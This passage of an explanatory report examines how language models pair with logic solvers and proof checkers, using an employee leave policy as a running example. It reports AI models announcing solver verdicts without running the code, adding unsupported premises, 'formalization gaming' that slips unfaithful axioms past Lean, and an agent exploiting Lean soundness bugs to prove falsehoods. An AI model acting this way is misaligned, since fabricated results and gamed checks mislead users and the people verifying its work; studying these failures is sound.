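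GPT-4 either reasoned in text or wrote the conditions as a Prolog program, which an interpreter then ran. On 12 constraint problems like the one about the queue, its success rate was 8% in text and 100% with Prolog. On 12 problems that gave step-by-step instructions for updating a game, Prolog raised the rate from 8% to 66.7%. The researchers also rewrote ten problems so that zero to four of the quantities depended on each other. GPT-4 solved none of the versions with four in text, but it did consistently well with Prolog.

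These are small samples, and 8% of 12 is a single problem. The design also favoured Prolog. If a program failed to run, GPT-4 could write another, up to a limit. The prompt encouraged GPT-4 to work out unstated information in comments beside the code, so it did some of the reasoning as well as the translation. The older GPT-3.5 correctly encoded only about half of the constraint problems, which shows how much the result depended on the translator.

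A developer could also build logic into the neural network itself. Chen compared this integrated approach with the hybrid one, in which a language model passes formulas to a separate solver. In Chen's integrated network, every artificial neuron becomes a logic gate, a unit such as AND or OR that turns two yes-or-no inputs into one output. Gates are all-or-nothing, so the usual training method, which makes many tiny adjustments, can't work on them directly. During training, each neuron therefore computes

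c = σ(w₁a + w₂b + w₃ab + w₄),

where a and b are the inputs, the w's are adjustable weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the program rounds the neuron's output for each of the four possible pairs of inputs to 0 or 1, and the four results determine which of the 16 possible gates it has become.

Chen never tested the two designs on the same task. The gate network can't read text, so it classified records from two tables of data. It scored 78.6% on breast cancer data, where an ordinary small network scored 75.3%, and the two networks were level on census data. The hybrid answered yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as the one about Leonardo da Vinci and Jackson Pollock. It got 54.5% right, where guessing would get about half. The small language model that supplied its facts got 60.6% right using chain-of-thought reasoning.

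Chen still judged the hybrid more promising because it keeps the language model's knowledge and a person can read its formulas, whereas nobody could follow an argument that ran through the 640 gates of the breast cancer network. Chen attributed the hybrid's shortfall in accuracy mainly to translation. For instance, one premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", and the solver cannot compare them.

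### What current models do without a solver

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long draft before they answer and can try possibilities and backtrack within it. These models have weakened the premise that translating a problem is easier for a language model than reasoning through it.

In 2025, Amonkar and colleagues gave six models 100 problems from each of four sets: arranging meetings in a calendar, planning trips, planning a day of meetings around a city, and logic-grid puzzles. Each model answered directly and also wrote programs to find the answer, with up to five chances to revise a program that failed to run or found no solution. For the four reasoning models, the programs did worse than the direct answers in 12 of 16 pairings of model and problem set. For the other two models, the programs did worse in 4 of 8.

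The programs also lost accuracy on problems with more conditions, where theory predicts that translating a problem should have an advantage over solving it. As a problem gains conditions, its description grows slowly but the number of possible answers grows very quickly. In 10 of the 12 pairings that the researchers examined, accuracy on the fifth of the problems with the most conditions was less than half of that on the fifth with the fewest. A manual check found that most errors came from conditions the model had written down wrongly, such as a mistaken time.

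The 2026 study by Amonkar and colleagues gives indirect evidence of how well reasoning models solve such problems. Of the complete answers that the models worked out while translating, and that the researchers could check, DeepSeek got 2% wrong, Qwen 11% and GPT-OSS 13%. But the models can generate much more text when solving larger problems, while a solver generates none. Solving took the models about 3,900 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem in the smallest third of the city-meeting problems and about 11,000 in the largest third.

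In 2026, Canoğlu and Qara reran Logic-LM and LINC with five newer models and compared the two systems with other methods. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. The last column shows results for their own system, in which the prover can change a verdict only if it is "uncertain".

| Test set | Direct answer | Short chain of thought | Whole problem translated for a prover | Logic-LM | LINC | Model proposes, prover checks |
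|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.0 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 78.0 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA | 65.4 | 65.0 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter | 83.2 | 87.0 | 97.2 | 81.6 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 95.2 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Translating the whole problem scored ten points higher than a short chain of thought on ProofWriter and three points lower on FOLIO. The combined method did best on the two hardest sets. Its language models often derived correct intermediate facts but answered "uncertain" before reaching the conclusion, and the prover could then complete the derivation. Most of the five models are small, cheap versions, such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the chains of thought were short. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 perform when they reason at length.

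Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, found a similar split between test sets. Their system identifies the type of problem and sends it to one of four solvers. With GPT-4o as the translator, it scored 92.1% on a mixture of five sets, against 75.1% for the best method without a solver. On FOLIO alone, it scored lower than the best method without a solver, with 69.1% against 76.0% using GPT-4o and 52.0% against 73.5% using DeepSeek-V3.1.

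Some comparisons in that study overstate the benefit of the solvers. DeepSeek-V3.1's direct answers scored 7.8% on PrOntoQA, where random guessing would score about 50%. Bad reasoning alone would not put a model so far below chance, so the test probably marked many answers wrong because of their format. By contrast, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 48.7% of the mixture right by answering directly but only 8.0% through the solvers, because it could seldom write valid formulas without extra training.

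A solver's remaining advantage can be small even on a task that suits it. *PrologMCP* (2026) tested problems in which "not" doesn't follow Prolog's usual rule, negation as failure. When Claude and GPT-4.1 wrote Prolog programs that encoded the intended rule, they got 100% and 99% right. Models that reasoned in text got 95% and 94%, and their errors came from applying the usual rule despite instructions to use the other one.

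Across these studies, solvers help most with text made from templates, where each sentence corresponds to one formula. They help least, or do harm, with text that people wrote freely. Ana's leave policy was written freely, but a company can translate a policy once and have a person correct the translation, which none of these tests allowed.

### When the language model writes the proof

In the most striking recent results in mathematics, the language model and the separate reasoner have swapped roles. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, written by their models, that VP ≠ VNP. Whether this was true had been an open question since the late 1970s. The statement is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Lance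 Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Both are sums of products, where each product takes one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The subtractions make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a table with n rows in roughly n³ steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n.

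Both companies also supplied versions in Lean, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks each step. The language model did the reasoning, and Lean only checked it. Kambhampati and colleagues recommended this arrangement of a proposer with an external checker for planning in 2024, but they did so because they held that language models could not plan by themselves. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi similarly attributed the models' failures to generating text one piece after another, which limited their ability to go back and correct an error. But a model that can write a long draft can reject an idea halfway through and start again.

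The claim that language models cannot reason is therefore false, and can no longer support an argument for separation. The argument for a checker needs only the weaker premise that language models sometimes make mistakes that readers find hard to spot. That is still true, and it matters more as the proofs become longer and more original, because few people can review them.

The kernel can't check whether the theorem written in Lean is VP ≠ VNP. A person has to read the definitions of the permanent and of an allowed computation, and confirm that they match what mathematicians mean. This takes far less work than checking the whole proof, partly because mathematicians have already defined these terms precisely, whereas the terms in a leave policy have no precise definitions until somebody writes them.

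The case for letting a solver do the search is now narrower. Solvers are still cheap to run on the problems they handle well, which matters for a company that answers thousands of routine questions a day. A complete solver can also prove that a problem has no solution. If a language model fails to find a timetable that satisfies every condition, a better model might still find one, but if a complete solver returns "unsat", no timetable satisfies the conditions as written.

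### Reading and changing the rules

An organisation may want more than accuracy from a system that decides about leave or loans, because somebody may have to explain a decision or correct the system after a mistake. The argument from audit is that people can read explicit rules and the solver applies exactly those rules, so a reviewer can trace a wrong answer to its source.

*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system for ordering problems that keeps three separate records: the claims the language model extracted from the text, the relations a fixed procedure derived from those claims, and the order the solver chose. Suppose the text puts Ann after Bob but the answer puts her before him. If the first record already has her before Bob, the error came from the language model's extraction, and nobody needs to examine the solver's search.

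The translation is the weak point, because the records don't show why the language model extracted the claims it did. Chen replies that people have the same limitation, and that an argument is logical if its conclusion follows from its premises, however the speaker's brain retrieved them. This defends the logic of the answer, but a reviewer of Ana's case also needs the premises to be true. The reviewer can check this by comparing the formulas with the policy, without knowing how the model produced them.

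A rule in a separate reasoner is also easier to update than a fact that a language model has absorbed in training. If the company lowers its requirement from 12 months to 6, an engineer changes one number in the rule, and every later verdict uses the new number. The solver can also search for an employee whom the old and new rules treat differently, which would expose an unintended effect before the change goes live. To update a fact in a language model, as Mahowald and colleagues explain, an engineer has to locate it among the model's parameters and alter it, together with the facts that depend on it, without disturbing the rest.

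But a company can put the text of its policy into the prompt instead of training it into a model. Anyone in the personnel department can then change "12" to "6" in plain English, which is easier than editing logic. The advantage of a formal rule is that the new threshold is certain to apply to every case the solver receives, while a language model will only very probably follow the new text. The disadvantage is that the rule is a second version of the policy, which somebody must keep consistent with the first. The mismatch over "12+ months" in AWS's documentation shows how easily the two can come to differ.

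Size also affects readability. A rulebook with hundreds of formulas is as hard to take in as Chen's 640 gates. Reviewing a single decision is easier, because its proof cites only the rules it uses.

### What a one-way pipeline wastes

Bembenek (2025), in *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc*, accepts the value of symbolic guarantees but objects to running the language model and the solver one after the other. A solver often has many permitted next steps, and a poor early choice can lead to a lot of extra searching. The language model may be able to predict which rule matters, since it has processed the question and was trained on many similar ones. But a one-way pipeline passes only the formulas to the solver, so the solver cannot use that prediction. The solver then returns a result without any account of why it holds, and the language model may misinterpret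 it.

Bembenek argues that having the language model guess and a checker respond repeatedly does not solve this problem. Nothing forces the model to use the checker's feedback, so it could repeat a rejected guess forever, even when the number of possible answers is finite.

His alternative, a neurosymbolic transition system, keeps two records side by side. One is the symbolic state, which contains what the system has derived so far. The other, which he calls intuition, could simply be text for a language model to read. The system proceeds as follows:

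1. The language model reads the problem and guesses a complete derivation.
2. The symbolic program searches for a derivation and tries the guessed steps first.
3. Whenever it derives something new, the system adds a note to the intuition.
4. If it finds that part of the guess cannot be derived, the language model receives this information and guesses again.

The symbolic program takes only steps that its rules permit, so a bad guess from the language model can waste time but can't produce a false conclusion. If the symbolic program always stops within a certain number of steps, the combined system does too. And if the program eventually tries every possible derivation, it will find a proof whenever one exists, even if all the guesses are useless.

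Little evidence supports the proposal so far. Bembenek reports one small trial, where ChatGPT produced successful derivations for a set of programming-language rules, and gives no measurements of speed or accuracy. The possible gain also depends on the problem. A solver answers Ana's question almost instantly, so there is no search to shorten, but a proof about a large program may involve an enormous number of choices.

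His criticism applies to the one-way flow of information and does not weaken the case for separation. In a transition system, the symbolic program still performs every inference, and the language model can influence the order of the search but cannot override the result.

### Meaning that resists encoding

All of these designs assume that somebody can write the problem in a formal language. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are terrible at designing AI systems*, describes a case where this failed. A user asked an AI agent to build a tool that would flag contradictions among an assistant's stored memories. The agent tried to convert each memory into logical statements and compare them with a solver, but after weeks of work the tool still did not function. Goedecke says it failed because no mechanical method can determine whether two ordinary sentences express the same proposition. He would instead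 have asked a language model whether the memories conflict.

This is a single secondhand anecdote, but the difficulty is general. Take the notes "Ana prefers to work alone" and "Ana enjoyed running the team project". Whether they conflict depends on how strong the preference is, what running the project involved, and whether people can enjoy exceptions to their habits. A translator would have to settle these questions before the solver could compare the notes. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi, who favour solvers, acknowledge that Prolog cannot supply information that a text only implies, and leave that work to the language model.

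The objection has less force where an institution has already fixed its terms. A leave policy can define a month of service, and a personnel database can record who is on probation. Even there, rules often contain words that nobody has defined. Suppose that Ana's policy also allows leave "in exceptional circumstances", and that her home has flooded. An engineer can encode the clause with a predicate:

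∀x (exceptional(x) → leave(x))

The solver will apply this rule without error, but it can't work out from the policy whether a flood is exceptional. If the language model adds exceptional(ana) to the premises, the solver's verdict of "follows" is sound, but Ana's leave depends entirely on the language model's judgment that her flood is exceptional.

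## What a correct reasoner guarantees about the final answer

As the case of the flooded home shows, a correct solver guarantees a correct answer only if the steps around it also succeed.

### Three conditions for a correct answer

Huang and Deng set out these conditions for yes-or-no questions. Suppose Ana asks whether the policy guarantees her leave. The true answer, p*, is "no", because nobody has established that she is off probation. The language model turns her question into a formula φ, which combines the policy, her 14 months and the statement "Ana may not take leave". This formula may differ from φ*, the one that expresses her question correctly. D(φ) is the verdict that a sound and complete solver gives for φ. The system passes a verdict v to the narrator, and a fixed rule ρ maps each verdict to its meaning for the user, here "unsat" to "yes" and "sat" to "no". The narrator then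 writes the answer a, whose stated conclusion is ê(a).

Each step has its own condition:

- Formalization: D(φ) = D(φ*). The formula that the model wrote has the same verdict as the correct one.
- Verdict: v = D(φ). The narrator receives the verdict that the formula really has.
- Narration: ê(a) = ρ(v). The answer states the conclusion that the verdict implies.

If all three hold, the answer is correct:

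ê(a) = ρ(v) = ρ(D(φ)) = ρ(D(φ*)) = p*

If the narration is faithful, ê(a) = ρ(v). If the verdict is correct, v = D(φ), and if the formalization is faithful, D(φ) = D(φ*). Together these give ê(a) = ρ(D(φ*)), which equals p* because φ* is defined as the formula whose verdict answers the question. The solver's correctness guarantees only that v = D(φ). The same argument works for the four verdicts in Ana's original case if ρ has four outputs.

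The formalization condition is weaker than logical equivalence. Suppose Ana adds that she is not on probation. The full rule and the rule without the probation condition then both give "follows", so the shortened rule is good enough for her question. It would fail for an employee who is on probation. A company that translates its policy once and uses the translation for every employee needs a formula equivalent to the intended one. A formula that matches some other reasonable reading may not be enough, because the choice between "if" and "if and only if" changes the verdict for employees on probation.

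The verdict condition can fail even with a perfect solver if the system doesn't run it. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports cases in which language models wrote solver code and announced results such as "Entailment" or "Contradiction" without running it. When the code was run, the solver returned "Neutral".

### Two errors can cancel

The conditions are sufficient for a correct answer but not necessary. Suppose the translator drops the probation condition. The solver correctly returns "unsat", which means "yes", but the narrator mistakes "unsat" for a refusal and writes, "No, the policy does not guarantee you leave." Ana gets the right answer even though both language steps failed.

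If the reasoner's verdict is correct for the formula and there are only two possible answers, the final answer is correct whenever both language steps fail, because the narration error reverses the translation error. With more possible answers, the two errors can also produce another wrong answer. A developer who tests only final answers counts the cancelled errors as successes.

### The arithmetic of errors

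Suppose formalization fails on 8% of questions, narration fails on 2%, and the verdict never fails. An answer can be wrong only if some step fails, which happens on at most 8 + 2 = 10% of questions. At least 90% of the answers are therefore right, whether or not the failures are related.

For yes-or-no questions, accuracy depends on how often formalization and narration fail on the same question, because the two errors then cancel. If they never fail together, accuracy is 90%. If the failures are independent, both steps fail on 0.16% of the questions and accuracy is 90.3%. If narration fails only where formalization has already failed, the errors cancel on 2% of the questions and accuracy rises to 94%. In that last case, a perfect narrator would lower accuracy to 92% by removing the cancellation.

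A better solver cannot raise the 90% bound, since the solver causes none of the 10% error. Halving the translation errors would raise the bound to 94%. Eliminating the narration errors alone, for example by printing the conclusion from a fixed template, would raise it to 92%.

The risk of a formalization error grows with the number of premises. If a model translates each of ten premises correctly with probability 0.98, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With twenty premises the figure is about 67%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, the model would need to translate each one correctly about 99.5% of the time. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic. A model that mistranslates "month of service" in one rule will probably mistranslate it in every rule that contains it, so the same number of errors would affect fewer policies.

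Some mistranslated premises also make no difference. If the proof behind "follows" uses only three of the ten premises, errors in the other seven can't undo it, because in ordinary logic a proof stays valid when other premises are added or corrected. All three premises are correct about 94% of the time. A reviewer can therefore confirm a "follows" by checking only the question and the premises the proof cites against the original text, provided that the premises don't contradict each other. An error in any of the ten premises could make "undetermined" wrong, because the correct translation might have settled the question.

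### What a certificate adds

The 0% for the verdict is also an assumption. *Once4All* (2025) describes a program that tests SMT solvers on automatically generated formulas. The program found 43 bugs that the solvers' developers confirmed. Most caused crashes, but four were soundness bugs, which make a solver return a wrong verdict. Three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for over six years. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example that can be checked by hand. The constraints are that B is a set of numbers from 0 to 3, that B contains 0, and that the union of B with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three, but Z3 in its default configuration returned "unsat", meaning that no such set exists.

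A certificate for "unsat" is a proof, and Philipp gives a small one with two unknowns, x and y, each true or false, and four conditions, where ∨ means "or":

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

The certificate first adds "x" as line 5, citing lines 1 and 2, because if x were false, line 1 would require y to be true and line 2 would require it to be false. It then lists a contradiction, citing lines 5, 3 and 4, because with x true, line 3 requires y to be true and line 4 requires it to be false. The checker is simple because it follows the cited lines and doesn't have to search.

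If the system accepts a verdict only with a valid certificate, v = D(φ) no longer depends on the solver being correct. Requiring a certificate would also have exposed the models in *Know Your Limits* that reported results without running the solver, because they would have had no certificate.

The condition now depends on the checker, which can have bugs too. Philipp found that lrat-check, a widely used checker, accepted an invalid proof that the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) is unsatisfiable, although it is true whenever x₂ is true. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports similar bugs in Lean. One recent version fixed a soundness bug in the kernel, and a later one fixed three more soundness issues that AI testing had found. An OpenAI agent had turned one of these into two ways of proving a falsehood. Checking the same certificate with several independently written programs reduces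 this risk. Philipp had AI agents write two checkers for most certificate formats and prove both sound.

Even a perfect checker can approve a valid proof of the wrong problem. Many solvers let a program add a temporary assumption, run a query and then withdraw the assumption. Philipp found that Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs, ignored the withdrawals. It returned "unsat" for problems whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, and a formally verified checker accepted the proof. In Ana's case, a solver with this bug would keep the assumption that she may not take leave while testing whether she may. It would return "unsat", and the system would tell her that the policy doesn't allow her to take leave. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original problem instead of relying on the solver's version.

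No certificate extends back to the English text. As with VP ≠ VNP, this matters less where mathematicians have already agreed on the definitions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with many consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he wrote with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts that Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it within a day, before anyone had written out the full argument for human readers. People still had to judge the formal statement, which mathematicians had written into Lean's library years earlier.

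### Timeouts and bad premises

Huang and Deng assume that the solver always reaches a verdict, and they left formulas that timed out of their experiments. A sound solver that sometimes fails to reach a verdict guarantees only that the verdicts it does return are right. A system could meet this standard by answering almost no questions, so a developer also has to report what share of questions it answers.

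In first-order logic, a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually confirm every "follows" result by finding a proof. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the search may never end. No general method can tell whether waiting longer would help, so no program can confirm every "undetermined" result.

A solver also takes its premises as given. If the personnel database lists 14 months of work for Ana when she has worked only 10, the solver's verdict of "follows" can be correct even though the answer is false. The translator can also introduce false premises. In *Know Your Limits*, language models added assumptions about harm that were not in the legal texts.

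Contradictory premises do more damage, because every statement follows from them. Suppose a company encodes both its old policy, which grants leave after 12 months, and its new one, which denies leave before 18. Ana has worked 14 months and is off probation, so the premises imply both that she may take leave and that she may not. They also imply that the company owes her a car. Since she may take leave, "Ana may take leave or the company owes her a car" is true. But she may not take leave, so the company must owe her a car. A solver would return "follows" for the car, with a valid certificate.

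The pair of queries behind AWS's labels detects this and returns IMPOSSIBLE. A system that runs only the first query would tell Ana about the car. Lean gives no warning either, because a theorem whose conditions can never be met is true and has a valid proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that found hundreds of defects in Lean test sets, including theorems of this kind. To rule this out, someone has to prove separately that the conditions can be met.

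### Does certified correctness require a symbolic checker?

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, argue that conventional software should always check a neural network's answer before it reaches the user. They limit this claim to problems with explicit, strict constraints, where checking a solution takes much less computation than finding one and a violation is expensive, such as scheduling and product configuration. Their test case is Sudoku.

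Their main argument is that a certificate applies to a single answer, while accuracy is an average over many. Someone using a network that is right 99.9% of the time still doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong. Accuracy can also fall sharply on unfamiliar problems. SATNet, a network that learns the rules of Sudoku from examples, solved 98.3% of puzzles that started with 31 to 42 digits but only 3.2% of those that started with 17 to 34. A newer network, AKOrN, solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles, using 4,096 attempts at each. These are small specialized networks, so we can't infer much from their scores about the best language models of late 2026, but the argument about averages applies to any model.

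Kong and colleagues propose a loop in which a network suggests answers and a checker tests them. It is like the loop Kambhampati and colleagues designed for planning, except that a conventional solver takes over after a fixed number of failed rounds. Every Sudoku grid the system returns has passed a sound check or come from a sound solver, so the grid satisfies the constraints however bad the network is. The solver must still finish in time, which is easy for Sudoku but not for every scheduling problem.

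Kong and colleagues also say that a network with no checker and no constraints built into its structure would refute their argument if it violated the constraints on fewer than 1% of unfamiliar problems. This test addresses only part of their argument. Such a network would show that learned rules can carry over to new problems, but its users would still not know which answers violated the constraints.

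A printed Sudoku grid is already a formal problem, so a system given one doesn't have to formalize anything. A system that reads the grid from a picture does, and it can make mistakes. NeurASP uses a neural network to recognize the digits and a solver to complete the puzzle. Its solutions satisfied every constraint for the digits the network had read, but if the network misreads a digit, the solver can return a correct solution to a different puzzle.

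Kong and colleagues argue that a strong language model would not make the symbolic checker unnecessary. If the model translates a claim into Lean, Lean's kernel is still the checker, so this is an instance of their own design. If the model judges the proof itself, it will sometimes accept a wrong answer, so its approval makes an answer probable but doesn't certify it.

That reply is convincing for the proof, but something still has to check the translation. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks both. One language model solves a mathematics problem, and another writes the problem and the proposed answer as a Lean theorem. A third judges whether the theorem matches the original problem, a fourth writes the proof, and Lean checks it. The system solved every problem in three sets of competition questions and, with one choice of solving model, all six problems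 of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Leang and colleagues still call its output a "soft" certificate, because only a learned judge checks that the theorem matches the problem.

Kong and colleagues define a system as certified only if every output passes a symbolic check. If that check had to cover the whole path from the user's words, the definition would exclude Magenta and every other system that starts from ordinary language, because someone or something has to interpret the English before comparing it with a formula. Their position therefore applies to the verdict and cannot extend to formalization.

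### A language model inside the logic

Some guarantees seem to cover the language model as well. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) extend their 2025 method, in which a language model supplies facts while the reasoning core is working. When the core needs the truth value of a basic statement, such as "Valium is nonaddictive", it sends the model two separate queries, one on whether the model can verify the statement and one on whether it can refute it.

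Allen and colleagues tried this on 400 statements they made from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The table shows the average results for three large models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model can verify it | Model can refute it | How the logic treats the statement | Share of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | 21% |
| no | yes | false | 38% |
| yes | yes | contradictory | 30% |
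| no | no | unknown | 11% |

The models contradicted themselves on almost a third of the statements. In ordinary logic a single contradiction would imply every statement, so the researchers use a paraconsistent logic, which blocks the argument that led from Ana's leave to the car. They demonstrated this on 228 statements about medicines, some deliberately false, such as a rule that drugs of Valium's class are nonaddictive. The reasoning core derived 712 further statements, and the language model's replies exposed 92 contradictions, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules implied were nonaddictive. A reviewer could see which conclusions were in dispute, and the others remained usable.

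The title's "sound and complete" refers to two theorems about this logic. If its rules derive a conclusion from some premises, the conclusion holds under every assignment of values that a language model could supply. Conversely, if a conclusion holds under every such assignment, the rules can derive it. The proof shows that any set of replies from a language model is an assignment that the logic already allowed, and that the system could store any allowed assignment as if a model had supplied it. The two sets of assignments are therefore the same, so earlier theorems about the logic carry over. The proof requires only that a stored value never changes, so it would also work if coin tosses supplied the values.

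Allen and colleagues state that the theorems do not concern the quality of the values, and that a wrong "true" or "false" leads to wrong conclusions, as it would in any knowledge base. In terms of Huang and Deng's conditions, the theorems support the verdict, and the model's replies are among the premises.

The researchers measured that quality separately, with a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to true and false statements. On the GPQA statements, the large models scored 0.70 with the two questions and 0.63 when they had to choose directly between true and false. The 0.70 covers only the 59% of statements on which the two replies gave a definite value, so part of the gain may come from leaving out harder statements. Leaving statements undecided can be worthwhile in medicine, where a doctor can review them. But the definite values were often wrong too, and a user could not identify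 the wrong ones from any theorem about the logic.

### "Will always reason correctly"

Elemental Cognition says the engine behind its travel planner "by design, will always reason correctly". In Huang and Deng's terms, this is a claim about the verdict, v = D(φ). The claim is plausible, although a sound design doesn't rule out programming errors, as the bugs in Z3 show.

To check the formalization, the company relies on travellers to confirm their wishes and on an expert to confirm the airline rules. This division is sensible because travellers know where they want to go but could easily overlook a broken rule. The checks reduce translation errors but don't eliminate them, since people sometimes approve text they have only skimmed. The company describes no comparable check on the sentences that present the result. It can therefore promise a valid itinerary only if the encoded rules and wishes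 are right and the text matches the engine's result.

Anyone with the encoded rules could test that promise by checking a finished itinerary against each rule. The company also says the planner minimizes the total distance, which is harder to verify. An itinerary alone doesn't show whether a shorter valid one exists, so this claim needs a proof, just as "unsat" does.

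## How the translation into logic goes wrong

A certificate starts from the formulas, so it cannot show whether they match the user's words. Even defining a match is hard, because one English sentence can have several correct translations into logic.

### What makes a formalization faithful

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, give the example "Every student read a book", which has two readings:

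- ∀y (student(y) → ∃x (book(x) ∧ read(y, x)))
- ∃x (book(x) ∧ ∀y (student(y) → read(y, x)))

The sign ∃x means "there is at least one x". The upper formula means that each student read some book, perhaps a different one for each student. The lower formula means that there is a book they all read. The formulas differ in the scope of their quantifiers (∀ and ∃), which is the part of the formula that each quantifier governs. If Ben and Cara are the only students, and Ben read only *Emma* while Cara read only *Dracula*, the upper formula is true and the lower one is false.

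Both translations are correct, but the choice between them can change the verdict. Suppose a text states that every student read a book and that Ben and Cara are students, and the user asks whether there is a book that both have read. The solver returns "follows" with the lower formula and "undetermined" with the upper one.

Clark and Katz therefore count a formalization as faithful if it is logically equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. Two formulas are equivalent if they have the same truth value in every possible situation, even if they are written differently.

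It is difficult to decide which translations are "admissible". English grammar allows "Some clerk did not sign" to mean that no clerk signed, ¬∃x (clerk(x) ∧ signed(x)), but speakers normally mean that at least one clerk failed to sign. Clark and Katz built a program that derives readings from a grammar of English, and in one of their tests it accepted five translations with the unlikely reading, so a person still has to judge which readings are reasonable.

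People do not always agree on the correct formula for a sentence. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic examine 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, a set of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 wrote. The reviewers marked a sentence as ambiguous if they could defend several non-equivalent formulas for it, even with the meaning of every predicate fixed. In the end, they marked 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries. Before discussing their differences, they disagreed about ambiguity on 10.2% of the entries from FOLIO and 13% of those from MALLS.

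One recurring ambiguity also appears in Ana's policy. "An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission…" can give a sufficient condition or define the whole category, so both → and ↔ are defensible translations. Similarly, "either … or" may or may not exclude both, and "some pets" may mean one pet or at least two.

A formalization also has to use its symbols consistently across sentences. In the original FOLIO formulas for a story about a school club, one premise is about people who chaperone `highSchoolDance` and another is about people who chaperone `highSchoolDances`. A solver treats the two names as unrelated, so it can't combine the premises, even though a reader would take both to mean the same dances.

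### The kinds of error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts translation errors into mistranslated premises, fabricated premises, omissions and contradictions. The table below illustrates the main types with a short text: "Anyone who registers gets a card. Ben has registered." The text implies that Ben gets a card but leaves open whether Dana does.

| Error | What the translator writes | Verdict on "Ben gets a card" | Verdict on "Dana gets a card" |
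|---|---|---|---|
| None | ∀x (registered(x) → card(x)); registered(ben) | follows | undetermined |
| Wrong connective | ∀x (registered(x) ∧ card(x)) as the rule | follows | follows |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (registered(x) → card(x)) as the rule | undetermined | undetermined |
| Wrong direction | ∀x (card(x) → registered(x)) as the rule | undetermined | undetermined |
| Wrong scope | (∀x registered(x)) → (∀x card(x)) as the rule | undetermined | undetermined |
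| Dropped condition | ∀x card(x) as the rule | follows | follows |
| Invented premise | adds registered(dana) | follows | follows |
| Conclusion as premise | adds card(dana) | follows | follows |
| Omitted premise | leaves out registered(ben) | undetermined | undetermined |
| Induced contradiction | adds ¬registered(ben) | premises contradict each other | premises contradict each other |

Four of the errors produce an unsupported verdict of "follows" for Dana. Another four prevent the correct conclusion about Ben but leave Dana's verdict right, so a tester who asked only about Dana would miss them.

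Reversed rules occur in real data. MALLS contains the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." GPT-4's formula instead means that every relaxing vacation includes both.

The same error in Ana's policy would look like this:

∀x (leave(x) → (months(x) ≥ 12 ∧ ¬probation(x)))

This means that only employees who meet the two conditions may take leave, and it never grants leave. Ana's original question leaves out her probation status, so the correct and reversed rules both give "undetermined". The error appears when she adds that she is not on probation. The correct rule then gives "follows", but the reversed one still gives "undetermined", and the assistant wrongly tells her that the policy doesn't settle her question. If she is on probation, the reversed rule gives "is contradicted", which most readers of the policy would accept as correct.

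An invented premise does more harm in her case. The translator may reason that people who have worked somewhere for 14 months have usually finished their probation, and add:

¬probation(ana)

The rule is now correct and so is the solver's proof, and Ana gets a confident "yes" that rests on a guess about her.

### One pass or two stages

Kim and colleagues studied whether language models exploit a proof checker's inability to check the translation. They call an unfaithful translation "formalization gaming" if its errors allow a proof that a faithful translation would not. The definition does not require the model to intend this.

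Researchers tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, running each condition three times. They took 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, a set of multi-step logic problems. The models wrote each premise in Lean as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and the conclusion as a theorem. Lean therefore also accepted any extra axioms a model added.

In the one-pass method, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In the two-stage method, it wrote the axioms and theorem first. In a second call, it received this formalization with the original text and had to write the proof without changing the axioms or theorem. The model had up to three attempts at each call, with Lean's error messages as feedback.

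Lean code compiles if it is well formed and its proofs pass the check. The table gives averages over the three runs. Its last column covers only answers of "true" or "false", excluding "uncertain".

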